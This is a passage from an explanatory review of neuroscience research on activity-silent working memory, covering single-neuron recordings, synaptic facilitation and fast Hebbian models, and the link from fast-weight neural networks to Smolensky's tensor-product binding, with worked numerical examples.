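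The magnetic pulse may work differently. It made the EEG more variable. Simulating a reactivation in a model with silent storage also increased variability, because a noisy network sometimes recovers a fading trace and sometimes doesn't. Barbosa and colleagues therefore accept that these results could reflect memories held in synapses, but they caution that small shifts in the position of the magnetic coil might produce the same variability.

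Memories that people have finished using may be a better place to look for silent traces. The location a person or monkey remembered on one trial slightly biases the answer on the next, even though firing between the trials no longer reflects that location. Neurons that helped hold the memory keep firing in closer synchrony. This is fairly good evidence that short-lived traces exist outside firing rates, but much weaker evidence that anyone uses them to remember on purpose, since here they only interfere with the next answer.

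Researchers still disagree about what the flash does. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, write that it may perturb a network that the memory has altered, or it may improve the signal-to-noise ratio of a memory that is already active. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* uses the word "quiescent", which is safer because a signal too weak for scalp electrodes to detect may still be present.

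### Lapses within a single trial

Recordings from inside the brain can be much more sensitive, but for decades researchers recorded one or a few neurons at a time and averaged over many trials, which can make intermittent firing look steady. If a neuron fires in bursts at random moments that fill half of each delay, the average over several hundred trials will show it firing steadily at half its burst rate.

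Panichello and colleagues got round this with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that record at 384 points at once. Three monkeys saw a cue flash for 50 milliseconds at one of eight locations, remembered the location, and looked towards it after about a second and a half. Over 25 sessions, the researchers recorded 8,225 units (mostly single neurons, and some clusters they couldn't separate), or about 329 per session. For each moment of each trial, they trained a classifier on the other trials to tell the true location from the opposite one. They used its confidence in the true location to measure how much information the neurons' firing carried about the memory.

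On average, the classifier did better than chance throughout the delay, but on single trials its confidence repeatedly dropped and recovered. Two separate states fitted the data better than a single fluctuating level in 19 of the 25 sessions. The researchers called these states On and Off. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average and Off states 146. With an average of 2.35 On states and 3.74 Off states per trial, that gives about 450 milliseconds of On and 550 of Off from the cue to the end of the delay. The remaining third or so of the time met neither criterion, so the switching between On and Off was not always clear-cut.

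A classifier's confidence can also drop for trivial reasons, such as noise in the few neurons it relies on most. To rule this out, the researchers used half of the neurons to label the states and examined the other half. The location of the cue explained 8.2% of the variation in these neurons' firing in On states, but only 0.7% in Off states. In Off states, their firing also returned to its pre-cue level. The monkey's accuracy and speed were different when it had to respond during an Off state.

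Since the monkeys mostly answered correctly, something must have carried the location through the gaps. Panichello and colleagues looked for it in the timing of spikes, picking out pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, as would happen if a synapse connected them. Different pairs showed this timing for different remembered locations, even during Off states (p < 0.001). Pairs in which both neurons had responded to a particular cue also showed it for that cue 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. Both results would be expected if the cue had strengthened the synapses between the neurons.

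This is the most direct evidence so far for a fast-weight kind of memory in the prefrontal cortex, but it is still indirect. The "connections" are correlations between spikes, which a shared input from a third neuron can also produce. The brain also wasn't silent, since researchers can measure these correlations only when neurons fire. The researchers found no reliable dependence on location during On states (p = 0.129), which is odd because strengthened synapses shouldn't weaken whenever the neurons become active. Perhaps the measurement is noisier during On states.

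Mozumder and colleagues tested whether the neurons all go quiet together, using recordings from two macaques that remembered a location for three seconds. They pooled the spikes from groups of at least five neurons that preferred the same location and measured the longest gap in which none of them fired. Then they shuffled the trials so that each neuron's spikes came from a different trial, which breaks up any silences the neurons share. If such silences existed, groups that fire a lot should still have long gaps in the real data but not in the shuffled data.

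The test worked on simulated neurons with added silences of 100 milliseconds. The real neurons deviated in the opposite direction (p = 0.002). Their pooled spikes were more regular than chance, as if the neurons took turns covering the delay. In one trial, a population of 253 units fired above its earlier level in 57 of the delay's 60 intervals of 50 milliseconds. With a location that the same site did not favour, it did so in only one interval, so a researcher who tested that location might have concluded that persistent firing doesn't exist.

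Yet when Mozumder and colleagues applied a classifier like the one in the earlier study, they too found On and Off states. In Off states, prefrontal neurons lost about 78% of their tuning, the difference in firing between preferred and other locations. The neurons kept firing, but their firing carried little information about the location. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Panichello and colleagues found that firing returned to baseline, which averaged 5.8 spikes a second for each unit. Five neurons firing at that rate would together produce a spike about every 35 milliseconds, so a search for complete silence could easily miss a drop to baseline.

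Mozumder and colleagues simultaneously recorded from the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. During prefrontal Off states, parietal tuning fell by about 30%. The parietal cortex therefore partly shared the lapses, but its neurons kept most of their information and could in principle have passed it back to the prefrontal cortex when the lapse ended. That would explain how a memory survives an Off state without changed synapses. The researchers, however, think that short-term synaptic plasticity may bridge the lapses, though less reliably than firing, because Off states were associated with more errors.

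Another possibility fits neither of the two main theories. Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, found that certain neurons in the mouse hippocampus can keep themselves firing through mechanisms inside the cell. Such a neuron needs neither a loop of other neurons nor a changed synapse. In an artificial neural network, it would correspond to a unit that maintains its own activation.

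### Recordings from single human neurons

Some people with severe epilepsy who have electrodes placed in their brains before surgery agree to do memory tasks. In *Persistently active neurons in human medial frontal and medial temporal lobe*, such patients held up to three items in mind. Neurons in the hippocampus and the amygdala, two structures deep in the temporal lobe, kept firing for particular items, and their firing predicted what the person remembered. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex also kept firing, but their firing reflected the number of items and the task, not which items were held. *Persistent hippocampal neural firing and hippocampal-cortical coupling predict verbal working memory load* (Boran, Fedele and colleagues, 2019) found that hippocampal firing differed between successful and failed trials when people tried to remember letters.

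The case for silent storage rests most heavily on unattended items, which Paluch, Magnuski and colleagues tested in a 2025 experiment, *Unattended working memory items are coded by persistent activity*. Patients saw two familiar images, concentrated on one and kept the other for later. Science in Poland reports that neurons for the second image kept firing, although in a different pattern. The researchers could decode that image from cells they had already selected because they responded to particular images, but not from all the recorded cells together, according to the abstract quoted in a University of Cambridge seminar notice. In the full sample, many irrelevant neurons apparently obscured the few informative ones. A scalp electrode could miss the signal in the same way, because it sums the activity of enormous numbers of neurons.

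This result also contradicts an assumption many researchers had made, that the brain holds attended items through sustained firing and unattended items through changed synapses. Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020) had already warned against this assumption in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory*. Whether a person is currently using an item is a fact about behaviour, and it doesn't determine how the brain stores the item.

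Other human recordings complicate the idea that working memory depends on increased firing. Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, recorded 1,269 neurons while people kept a tone in mind and then adjusted another tone to match it. Most of the neurons whose firing changed while people held the tone fired less. A drop in firing can carry information just as well as a rise, so a brain area that looks quiet may still hold information in its firing.

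Some remembered information still does not appear in the firing. In *Phase of firing does not reflect temporal order in sequence memory*, 16 patients remembered the order of four pictures, performing well above chance. The recordings covered 1,420 units in the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus. A picture's position in the sequence affected neither the units' firing rates nor the timing of their spikes relative to brain waves. Temporary synaptic changes could hold the order, but so could neurons outside the recorded region.

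Electrical stimulation can test whether the firing matters in humans, as it can in monkeys. *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity*, a preprint from August 2025, combined stimulation of the human hippocampus with recordings from single neurons there and in the cortex. It concluded that persistent activity has a causal role in working memory. This counts against a purely synaptic account, but it doesn't exclude a mixed one in which firing periodically renews the synaptic changes and stimulation interrupts the renewal.

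### Silent working memory or episodic memory

Even if some memories survive without firing, they might not belong to working memory. Episodic memory also depends on rapid changes in synapses and needs no continuous firing, so people can remember yesterday's lunch without having thought about it ever since. Beukers, Buschman and colleagues argue in *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?* (2021) that episodic memory can explain the results without an additional store. In their account, a person stops maintaining an item when attention moves away from it and later retrieves it from episodic memory. Oberauer and Awh raise the same possibility in *Is There an Activity-silent Working Memory?* (2022).

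Psychologists had thought the standard tasks ruled this out. The tasks reuse the same few stimuli, so lasting traces of earlier trials should build up and make it hard to tell which item belongs to the current trial. Beukers and colleagues reply that people store each item together with its context and use the context to find it again. They suggest three kinds of context: a tag that changes with each trial, a code for the item's position, and a background state that drifts slowly. In the second experiment by Wolff and colleagues, the first flash would come soon enough that the background state still matched the one stored with both patterns. By the second flash, the state would have drifted too far and only position would help, so only the pattern at the position the person was now attending to would come back.

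The context acts as the key in a fast-weight memory. Suppose each key has length 1 and consists of a trial tag and a position code, each contributing half of the squared length. Suppose also that different tags are orthogonal, as are different codes. The key for the left pattern on this trial then has a dot product of 0.5 with the key for the left pattern on the previous trial, and with the key for the right pattern on this trial. A plain fast-weight matrix would return the wanted pattern plus half of each of the other two. Giving the trial tag a larger share of the squared length would reduce confusion with the previous trial but increase confusion within the current one. Beukers and colleagues avoid this mixture by assuming that the brain retrieves only traces whose match exceeds a threshold. In this example, any threshold between 0.5 and 1 would retrieve only the wanted pattern.

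Part of the evidence for their view comes from patients with damage around the hippocampus, who have trouble remembering visual material that is hard to put into words after delays of four seconds, and in one study after one second. People with classic amnesia do well on many short-term tests, which seems to count against the view, but they can rehearse words. Hoskin, Bornstein and colleagues (2018), in *Refresh my memory*, found that episodic memories also intrude on healthy people, who confused a few words they were holding in mind with others they had studied earlier in the same context. Magnetic stimulation is also known to affect the hippocampus through its connections with the cortex, so the pulse in Rose and colleagues' experiments could have set off an episodic retrieval.

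However, Rose and Chao (2022) note that brain scans during working memory tasks usually show hippocampal activity when people take in or retrieve an item, and only rarely late in the delay. They favour the view that temporary synaptic changes store the item in between. But this timing fits the episodic account equally well, since a lasting trace would need no hippocampal activity until retrieval. In *Ramping-up hippocampal ripples and their neocortical coupling support human visual short-term memory*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) linked visual short-term memory to brief, fast hippocampal rhythms called ripples and their coordination with the cortex. The hippocampus clearly takes part in some of these tasks, but Hawkins and Yonelinas (2024), in *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*, still describe its role in working memory as controversial.

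Showing that the hippocampus is unnecessary would not refute Beukers and colleagues, because they define episodic memory by how long its traces last, not where they are. They would attribute a silent memory in a patient without a hippocampus to lasting traces elsewhere. They also accept that short-lived synaptic changes occur in the prefrontal cortex and that both mechanisms may contribute. An experiment to distinguish the two mechanisms has to test whether the trace of an unattended item is still there minutes later, once the person no longer needs it.

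The outcome would determine which kind of human memory fast weights resemble. In both accounts, changed connections store the silent memory. If the changes fade within seconds, a matrix with rapid decay is a reasonable model of them. If they last, a better model is a matrix that hardly decays and relies on distinctive keys to keep old and new items apart, which would make it a model of episodic memory. A Gated DeltaNet layer could behave either way because its decay is adjustable.

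## Models that hold working memory in synapses

Experimenters can measure the strength of a synapse by attaching a fine glass pipette to a cell, but this is hard to do in an animal performing a memory task. Evidence for silent storage is therefore indirect, and researchers use models to test whether a given kind of synaptic change could hold a memory. The models use two kinds of synaptic change. In *facilitation*, a neuron's outgoing synapses strengthen whenever that neuron fires. In *fast Hebbian plasticity*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together.

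Only Hebbian short-term plasticity can store a new pair the way a fast-weight matrix does, but comparisons with machines often don't distinguish it from the non-Hebbian kind. *Associative memory of structured knowledge*, for instance, repeats a suggestion that fast weights are analogous to short-term synaptic plasticity in general.

### Facilitation

Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed the best-known facilitation model in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (2008). Two quantities determine how strongly a neuron's synapses act. One is u, the share of the available neurotransmitter that a spike releases, which rises as calcium builds up in the sending cell. The other is x, the share of the total supply that is available. If the neuron fires at rate R, they change as follows:

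du/dt = (U − u)/τ_F + U(1 − u)R

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_D − u x R

The first term in each equation pulls the quantity back to its resting value, which is U for u and 1 for x. The second term describes how firing raises u and lowers x. The synapse's strength is its fixed weight multiplied by u and x. Mongillo and colleagues set the time constant for calcium, τ_F, to 1.5 seconds and the time constant for the supply, τ_D, to 0.2 seconds, based on measurements in ferrets.

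Suppose U is 0.15, so u × x is also 0.15 at rest. If the neuron fires 20 times a second until both quantities settle, u rises to about 0.85 and x falls to about 0.23. Their product is then about 0.19, only slightly above its resting value. After the firing stops, the supply recovers faster than the calcium clears. Half a second later the product is about 0.6, four times its resting value, and after three seconds it is still 0.24. A weak input to the whole network during this time will mainly activate neurons with strengthened synapses. Their firing strengthens the synapses again, so occasional bursts can prolong the memory.

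In *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans*, Pals, Stewart and colleagues (2020) tested whether this mechanism could produce human behaviour. They simulated the three experiments in which Wolff and colleagues flashed an image to reveal silent memories. The simulated neurons did not fire between stimuli, yet the model could judge whether a test pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the remembered one. As the angle between the two patterns varied, its answers followed an S-shaped curve similar to people's.

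The model may also explain why the pattern that people no longer needed seemed to vanish. In the simulation, the cue briefly excited the neurons for the other pattern, which renewed their facilitation, while the unneeded pattern faded without being erased. People may therefore forget one pattern just by refreshing the other, though Pals and colleagues supplied the refreshing input themselves and did not model its source. They also found that performance broke down when the calcium time constant was below about one second. If calcium decays faster than that in people, the brain would have to refresh the synapses with bursts.

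A need for refreshing could also limit capacity. *Segmentation algorithms and modeling of recurrent bursting events* (2024) describes a model in which several groups of neurons each hold and replay one item, and all share a single pool of inhibitory neurons. Each group has to fire again before its synapses fade, so the model can maintain only a limited number of items. A fast-weight matrix doesn't have this constraint because its contents don't need replaying.

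### Why facilitation cannot store a new pair

Suppose a network sees a red object on the left and then a blue one on the right. It has a neuron for each colour and each side, and each colour neuron has a synapse of strength 1 onto each side neuron. Let facilitation double the strength of every synapse from a neuron that has fired, and let a Hebbian rule add 1 to a synapse whose two neurons have fired together. The synapses then have these strengths:

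| Synapse | Facilitation, either arrangement | Hebbian, red left and blue right | Hebbian, red right and blue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| red to left | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red to right | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| blue to left | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| blue to right | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Facilitation leaves the same trace whichever side each object was on. Activating the neuron for red excites "left" and "right" equally, so the network can recover which colours were shown but not where. With the Hebbian rule, red excites the correct side twice as strongly as the other. The change this rule makes to the synaptic weights is the sum of two outer products, one for each pair of colour and side.

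Each column of a fast-weight matrix contains the connections from one sending neuron. Facilitation multiplies a whole column by a single number, whereas an outer product can change each entry separately. This difference weakens the argument by Ba and colleagues that short-term synaptic changes can store far more values than activations can. The synaptic effects they cite depend on the sending neuron's activity, so in the model by Mongillo and colleagues they would store only about one value per neuron, no more than activations do.

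Facilitation could still store "red on the left" if the network already had a neuron for that combination, but the network would need another neuron for every other combination that might come up. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, consider it a severe shortcoming that facilitation can only reactivate patterns the network has already learned. The model by Pals and colleagues has this limit. They calculated in advance the connections that represent the patterns, and facilitation only marks which pattern appeared recently.

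### Fast Hebbian models

Fiebig and Lansner instead gave their network a Hebbian rule that acts within seconds. The rule estimates how often two neurons have recently been active together and divides this by how often they would be active together by chance. The synapse's strength depends on the logarithm of this ratio. If each neuron is active 10% of the time, they would both be active 1% of the time by chance. The connection is excitatory if they are active together more often than that, and inhibitory if less often. As with an outer product, each connection's strength depends on both neurons, although the formula is different.

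The network has 5,760 excitatory neurons in 16 groups, each divided into 12 clusters. A word is a pattern that activates one cluster in every group. Fiebig and Lansner presented 12 words, one every two seconds, and compared the network's recall with that of 500 adults who had heard lists of 12 nouns. The network recalled between five and eight words. Like the adults, it did best with words from the beginning and end of the list.

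The network recalled the last words well because their traces were fresh. The early ones survived because the network replayed them in short bursts during the pauses, when they had few competitors. Words in the middle had to compete with the early ones and were often forgotten. When Fiebig and Lansner reduced the background activity during the list, which largely stopped the replay, the network recalled only the last five words. Many of the missing words were still stored in the synapses, though. In a second simulation, the network recalled words from the middle of the list only 20–30% of the time without a cue, but about 80% of the time when it received half the pattern as a cue. People also did much better with cues. The researchers tuned the model towards human performance, so the match in overall scores is less impressive than the fact that one mechanism produces all these effects.

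Experiments provide evidence for fast Hebbian changes, but these may last too long for working memory. Fiebig and Lansner cite an experiment in which a single brief burst of stimulation strengthened synapses. The effect had a fast component with a time constant of 1.6 minutes and a slow one of 19 minutes, compared with five seconds in their model. In other experiments, the strengthening lasted six hours if the sending neurons hardly fired. Fiebig and Lansner infer that the decay depends on activity rather than time. Similarly, the fast weights of Ba and colleagues fade only when the network receives an input. A trace that can survive for hours would count as episodic memory under Beukers and colleagues' definition, even if a person first used it in a working memory task.

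Manohar, Zokaei and colleagues (2019), in *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory*, combined Hebbian synapses with sustained firing. Their model has 12 *feature neurons*, one for each of four colours, four orientations and four locations, and four *conjunctive neurons* with no fixed meaning. When a vertical red bar appears at the top left, the three matching feature neurons fire, and the conjunctive neurons compete until one wins. Hebbian changes strengthen the connections in both directions between the winner and the three feature neurons, so that they keep one another firing after the bar has gone. The firing stops when a second object appears, but the strengthened connections remain. If the "red" neuron is activated later, it revives the conjunctive neuron, which revives "vertical" and "top left".

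With these few neurons, the model reproduced several human results. It remembered the last object best, because the neurons representing that object were still firing, and its accuracy fell as the number of objects grew. It also made an error typical of people, recalling one object in place of another. On one trial, two conjunctive neurons competed for the second object and stored it poorly, and the model produced the fourth object when tested on the second. However, the model doesn't explain why people remember about four things, because Manohar and colleagues chose the number of conjunctive neurons. It also predicts that an unattended item produces no sustained firing, but Paluch and colleagues found such firing in patients.

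Hebbian changes could also link memories stored far apart. Fiebig, Herman and Lansner (2020), in *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity*, simulated a prefrontal area connected to two areas that hold long-term memories. When a memory in each of those two areas became active, fast changes in the prefrontal area linked them, and a cue for one then brought back the other. The prefrontal area stored a temporary index to the memories instead of a copy of them.

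A brain could use both Hebbian and short-term plasticity, and some models do. The model in *Short-term plasticity influences episodic memory recall* uses Hebbian plasticity to associate odours with the contexts in which they occurred, and short-term facilitation and depression to reflect how recently each item was active.

### Networks that learn to use their synapses

The models above show that changing synapses could hold working memory, but their designers built in that form of storage. Another approach is to train a network that can store information in either its activity or its synapses on a task, then look at where it keeps the information.

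In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2019), Masse, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks that required holding information through a delay. The networks had synapses like those in the model by Mongillo and colleagues. The researchers compared how much of the information they could read from the neurons' activity and from the synapses. According to *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task*, the networks could use both, but were more likely to use persistent activity when they had to manipulate the information than when they only had to maintain it.

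Information stored in a synapse affects other neurons only when the sending neuron fires. In the sum 79 + 86, the 5 in the units place could stay in silent synapses until the end, but the carried 1 has to affect neural activity when the network adds it to 7 and 8. In experiments, neurons may therefore fire less when people only hold something in mind than when they also work with it.

*Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues, 2022) compares trained networks with recordings from a monkey. The monkey saw an object, waited one to four seconds, and then had to pick it out from several. On half the trials, an irrelevant object appeared for a quarter of a second in the middle of the delay. The monkey chose correctly about 99% of the time. The researchers recorded from 256 electrodes in its prefrontal cortex and trained a decoder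 to identify the remembered object from the neurons' firing at each moment. The decoder's accuracy fell towards chance within about a second of the object's disappearance.

They then trained about 2,000 networks on the same task. Some had fixed synapses, some had synapses with facilitation and depression, and some had synapses that changed by a rule that depends on both of the neurons they connect. Others were LSTMs and GRUs, recurrent networks with built-in control over what they keep. They used the same kind of decoder on each network's activity as on the monkey's, and calculated how closely the two decoding accuracies correlated over time. In networks with fixed synapses, the object stayed readable from the activity throughout the delay. In networks with changing synapses, it became hard to read from the activity but remained readable from the synapses. These networks matched the monkey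 more closely, and those with the two-neuron rule matched it best across a wide range of settings.

That rule is close to a fast-weight rule. At each step the connections decay a little, and the network then subtracts from them the outer product of its activity with itself, with each entry multiplied by a trained number. The subtraction makes the rule *anti-Hebbian*, since neurons that fire together become less able to excite each other. The network therefore responds more weakly when a pattern it has just seen returns, which could be enough for it to recognise the pattern. Purely Hebbian rules were difficult to train. The anti-Hebbian connections had a time constant of only 200 milliseconds, but their contents lasted much longer because activity and connections kept renewing each other.

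The result is weaker evidence about the brain than it may seem. If a network's activity carries little information about the object during a delay, its changing synapses are the only other place to keep it. A measure that gives networks a higher score for losing this information from their activity will therefore favour silent storage. The conclusion thus depends on whether the monkey's neurons had stopped carrying the information in their firing. The electrodes picked up the combined spikes of several neurons at each site, which could mask the signal from a few informative cells, and the data came from a single animal, as Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge. They found that decoding from only a small share of the network's units didn't change the result, but this doesn't reproduce the effect of combining several neurons in one signal. The task also required memory for only one object at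 a time, so it cannot show whether the brain's synapses store new pairs.

Networks with changing synapses could also lose as many as half of their connections and still perform well, while those with fixed synapses deteriorated badly after losing 10–20%. But LSTMs and GRUs withstood damage even better and resembled the monkey's brain less, so robustness isn't a sign that a network works like a brain.

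Models differ on whether a silent memory can survive distraction. The networks with changing synapses in Kozachkov and colleagues' study were over 90% accurate whether or not an irrelevant object appeared. By contrast, Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021), in *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, found that silent memories did not survive distractors in their model of 40 areas of the monkey cortex. The model held these memories mainly in facilitated synapses from sensory areas to the frontal and parietal cortex. At a moderate dopamine level, it switched to persistent firing, which did resist distractors. The difference between the studies may come from training. Kozachkov and colleagues used two distractors that the network never had to remember, so it could learn to ignore them, whereas Froudist-Walsh and colleagues did not train their model on the task.

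### Fast weights in a real synapse

Irie and Gershman match the parts of a fast-weight layer to molecules in the synapse. They call this proposal "necessarily speculative", though experiments support several parts of it. It involves two kinds of receptor on the receiving neuron, both of which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. *AMPA receptors* open quickly and let in sodium, which makes the neuron more likely to fire. *NMDA receptors* also let in calcium, but only if the neuron is already partly excited.

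The firing rates of the sending neurons serve as both key and query. This is a simplification, since the two usually differ in an artificial network. The AMPA receptors serve as the fast-weight matrix W, because their number and conductance determine how strongly the sending neurons drive the receiving ones. Irie and Gershman cite evidence that Hebbian stimulation can change AMPA receptors within seconds, which is fast enough for at least some working memory tasks.

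The value to be stored is the amount of calcium that builds up in each receiving neuron. A second matrix, corresponding to the NMDA receptors, determines this amount from the same input. It can serve as a slow weight because NMDA receptors usually change more slowly than AMPA receptors, and experimenters can change either kind without the other. Calcium enters mainly through NMDA receptors, but Irie and Gershman treat the amount as a weighted sum of the input. They admit this is unrealistic because the receptors' response also depends on the neuron's voltage.

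The memory is written by changing each synapse in proportion to the sending neuron's firing multiplied by the receiving neuron's calcium level, so the changes across all synapses form an outer product. The biological evidence for this is fairly good. Calcium activates enzymes that attach phosphate groups to AMPA receptors, and this is the fastest known change after Hebbian stimulation. Facilitation also involves calcium, but in the sending neuron, where it cannot carry information about the receiving neuron.

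The simplified version is limited in what it can bind, because its calcium signal depends only on the sending neurons and the slow NMDA matrix. If the only sending neuron to fire is the one for red, the signal is the same whether the red object is on the left or the right. The sending neurons must therefore represent the location as well, or the value must come from another source. Irie and Gershman suggest that the hippocampus could use a separate source, with one region supplying the key and another the value for connections onto a third. Changes at these connections aren't Hebbian, because they don't depend on whether the receiving neuron fires, but they could still store pairs because two separate signals control them.

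The step from simple addition to the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one, is more conjectural. Irie and Gershman suggest that recent activity sets a calcium threshold, above which synapses strengthen and below which they weaken. If the new value is a calcium level of 3 and the neuron's current output is 1, the synapse should strengthen in proportion to the difference, 2. If the output is 3, the synapse should not change, and if it is 4, the synapse should weaken. For this to work, the threshold would have to match each neuron's output from moment to moment. Irie and Gershman cite models of plasticity, which have long used calcium thresholds, but no measurements of a threshold that follows a neuron's output so closely.

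Their account of decay is even less specific. Synaptic changes fade, for example as molecules turn over, and activity affects how fast they fade. This fits the constant decay in RetNet and the input-dependent decay in Mamba2 equally well.

A different objection concerns how the slow weights get their values. Developers usually train them by *backpropagation*, which passes the output error backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each weight. The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, and critics have long argued that the brain has no plausible way to do this. The objection applies equally to the networks that Kozachkov and colleagues trained.

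Irie and Gershman reply that training the slow weights can represent evolution, which shaped the brain's ability to learn, while changes in the fast weights represent learning itself. After training, each fast-weight change depends only on signals available at that connection. They add that researchers have also trained slow weights with evolutionary algorithms instead of backpropagation.

The reply works well for the general machinery of memory, such as the rule by which calcium changes a receptor, but less well for the rest of what slow weights contain. A network that can add 79 and 86 has learned during training what the digits mean and that 9 and 6 make 15, which people learn at school. NMDA receptors, the proposed counterpart of some of the slow weights, also change during an animal's life. The analogy therefore needs at least three timescales, for evolution, lifelong learning and working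 memory, and backpropagation covers the first two at once.

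## Binding items to roles with tensor products

A Hebbian synapse can record that the red object was on the left and the blue one on the right, which facilitation alone cannot do. Similarly, a memory that holds "loves", "John" and "Mary" must also record who loves whom. If a network stores a sentence by adding together a vector for each word, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" leave the same trace, because the order of addition makes no difference. Representing which item goes with which role is called *binding*, and the *binding problem* is the question of how a network of simple units can do it.

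A network with a separate unit for every possible fact would need about a million units to represent who loves whom among 1,000 people. Nothing would connect its unit for "John loves Mary" with its unit for "Mary loves John", yet anyone who can understand one of these sentences can understand the other. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (2010), in *Relational knowledge*, call this property systematicity and count it among the core properties of relational thought. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed his solution as a reply to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks were fundamentally unable to represent structure adequately.

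### Fillers and roles

Smolensky divides a fact into *roles*, such as lover and beloved, and *fillers*, the items that occupy them. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To store a fact, the network takes the outer product of each filler's vector with its role's vector and adds the results.

Let John be (2, 1) and Mary (1, 3), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1). The outer product of John and lover has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the outer product of Mary and beloved has the rows (1, −1) and (3, −3). Their sum, which stores "John loves Mary", has the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). "Mary loves John" would give (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two sentences have different representations.

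To find the lover, the network uses (1, 1) as a query, as a fast-weight layer would. This gives (4, 2), which is twice the code for John. Querying with the beloved role gives (2, 6), twice the code for Mary. The factor of two is the squared length of each role vector, so the network can divide by it. Either vector in an outer product can serve as the query, so a network can also use the code for John to look up his role.

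These role vectors are orthogonal. Overlapping roles cause interference, as in the fast-weight example where the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) turned the stored value (3, 1) into (3, 2.2). Smolensky showed that the information is still intact and that a different query can recover it. The query needs a dot product of 1 with the wanted key and 0 with the other. Here (1, −0.75) meets both conditions and retrieves exactly (3, 1) from the same matrix. Such queries exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. But each query depends on all the roles in use, so the network has to find new queries when the set of roles changes.

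With more roles than that, or with roles chosen at random, the memory deteriorates gradually. Smolensky calculated how many bindings it can hold before the expected interference is as large as the correct filler. This number grows with the square root of the number of entries in the role vectors, from about 13 bindings with 100 entries to about 26 with 400. The estimate is pessimistic because many of the errors have opposite signs and cancel out.

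### Two facts at once

Suppose the network also stores the fact that Tom loves Wendy in the same matrix. The lover role now returns the sum of John and Tom, and the beloved role returns the sum of Mary and Wendy. The matrix would contain the same numbers if John loved Wendy and Tom loved Mary. Smolensky described this problem himself, using pairs of letters.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, avoid it by multiplying the vectors for the relation and both people together:

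v_loves ⊗ v_John ⊗ v_Mary

The result is a cube of numbers, each the product of one entry from each vector. An array with any number of indices is a *tensor*, and the number of indices is its *order*, so a matrix has order two and this cube has order three. (Smolensky and Halford's group both call the order "rank", which means something else for matrices.) The scheme represents roles by dimensions of the cube instead of by vectors, so the lover's vector always runs along the second dimension and the beloved's along the third.

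To find out whom John loves, the network multiplies the cube by the vectors for "loves" and "John" and adds up along those two dimensions. If it has stored both facts and "loves" has length 1, the answer is:

(v_John · v_John) v_Mary + (v_John · v_Tom) v_Wendy

When John and Tom have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the first dot product is 1 and the second is 0, which leaves Mary. The two schemes compare as follows:

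| Question | Stored: John loves Mary, Tom loves Wendy | Stored: John loves Wendy, Tom loves Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of filler-role products: who is the beloved? | Mary + Wendy | Mary + Wendy |
| Product of relation and both people: whom does John love? | Mary | Wendy |

Halford and colleagues use arithmetic to show how much information the first scheme can lose. If a network binds numbers to the roles "first addend", "second addend" and "sum", and stores 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, the stored bindings don't show whether 2 and 3 add up to 5 or 9. Once the network has stored every addition fact, every number fills every role and the memory is useless. In Halford and colleagues' scheme, a query with 2 and 3 returns 5. The same memory can also hold multiplication facts, because a vector for the operation distinguishes them from addition facts, and in their simulations the two sets did not interfere.

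One way to fix the filler-role scheme is to give each fact a tag and multiply the tag into each of its bindings. Halford and colleagues object that people are unlikely to have a separate tag for every sum they know. The objection is weaker for working memory, which holds only a few facts at a time. In Manohar and colleagues' model, for example, the winning conjunctive neuron acts as a temporary tag that links an object's colour, orientation and location.

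Smolensky's remedy is to use more specific roles. John can fill the role "lover of Mary", which is a product of "lover" and "Mary". The whole binding is then a product of three vectors, as in the scheme of Halford and colleagues. Smolensky showed that one can always rewrite relations between several items in this way. The two schemes therefore use the same algebra but multiply different vectors. The choice still affects network size, because a product of three vectors with 100 entries each has a million entries, while a product of two has 10,000.

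### What the shared formula shows

Smolensky's sum for a single fact is also a fast-weight matrix, with the roles as keys and the fillers as values. He pointed out that building the sum one pair at a time is formally identical to Hebbian learning between role units and filler units. He also considered replacing the Hebbian rule with the delta rule, three decades before Schlag and colleagues tested it in language models. He noted that the delta rule would reduce interference but be harder to build, because it requires presenting the pairs repeatedly.

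Two systems that share a formula perform the same computation only if the vectors play the same part in both. In Smolensky's scheme, the vector for "lover" is the same whoever the lover is. A fast-weight layer learns whatever keys make its output more accurate. The key it forms at the word "John" could reflect John's role, the word itself, its place in the sentence or some mixture of these. To show that the layer binds fillers to roles, researchers would have to find similar keys for different lovers in different sentences. Exchanging the keys for lover and beloved in "John loves Mary" should then make the network answer as if Mary loved John.

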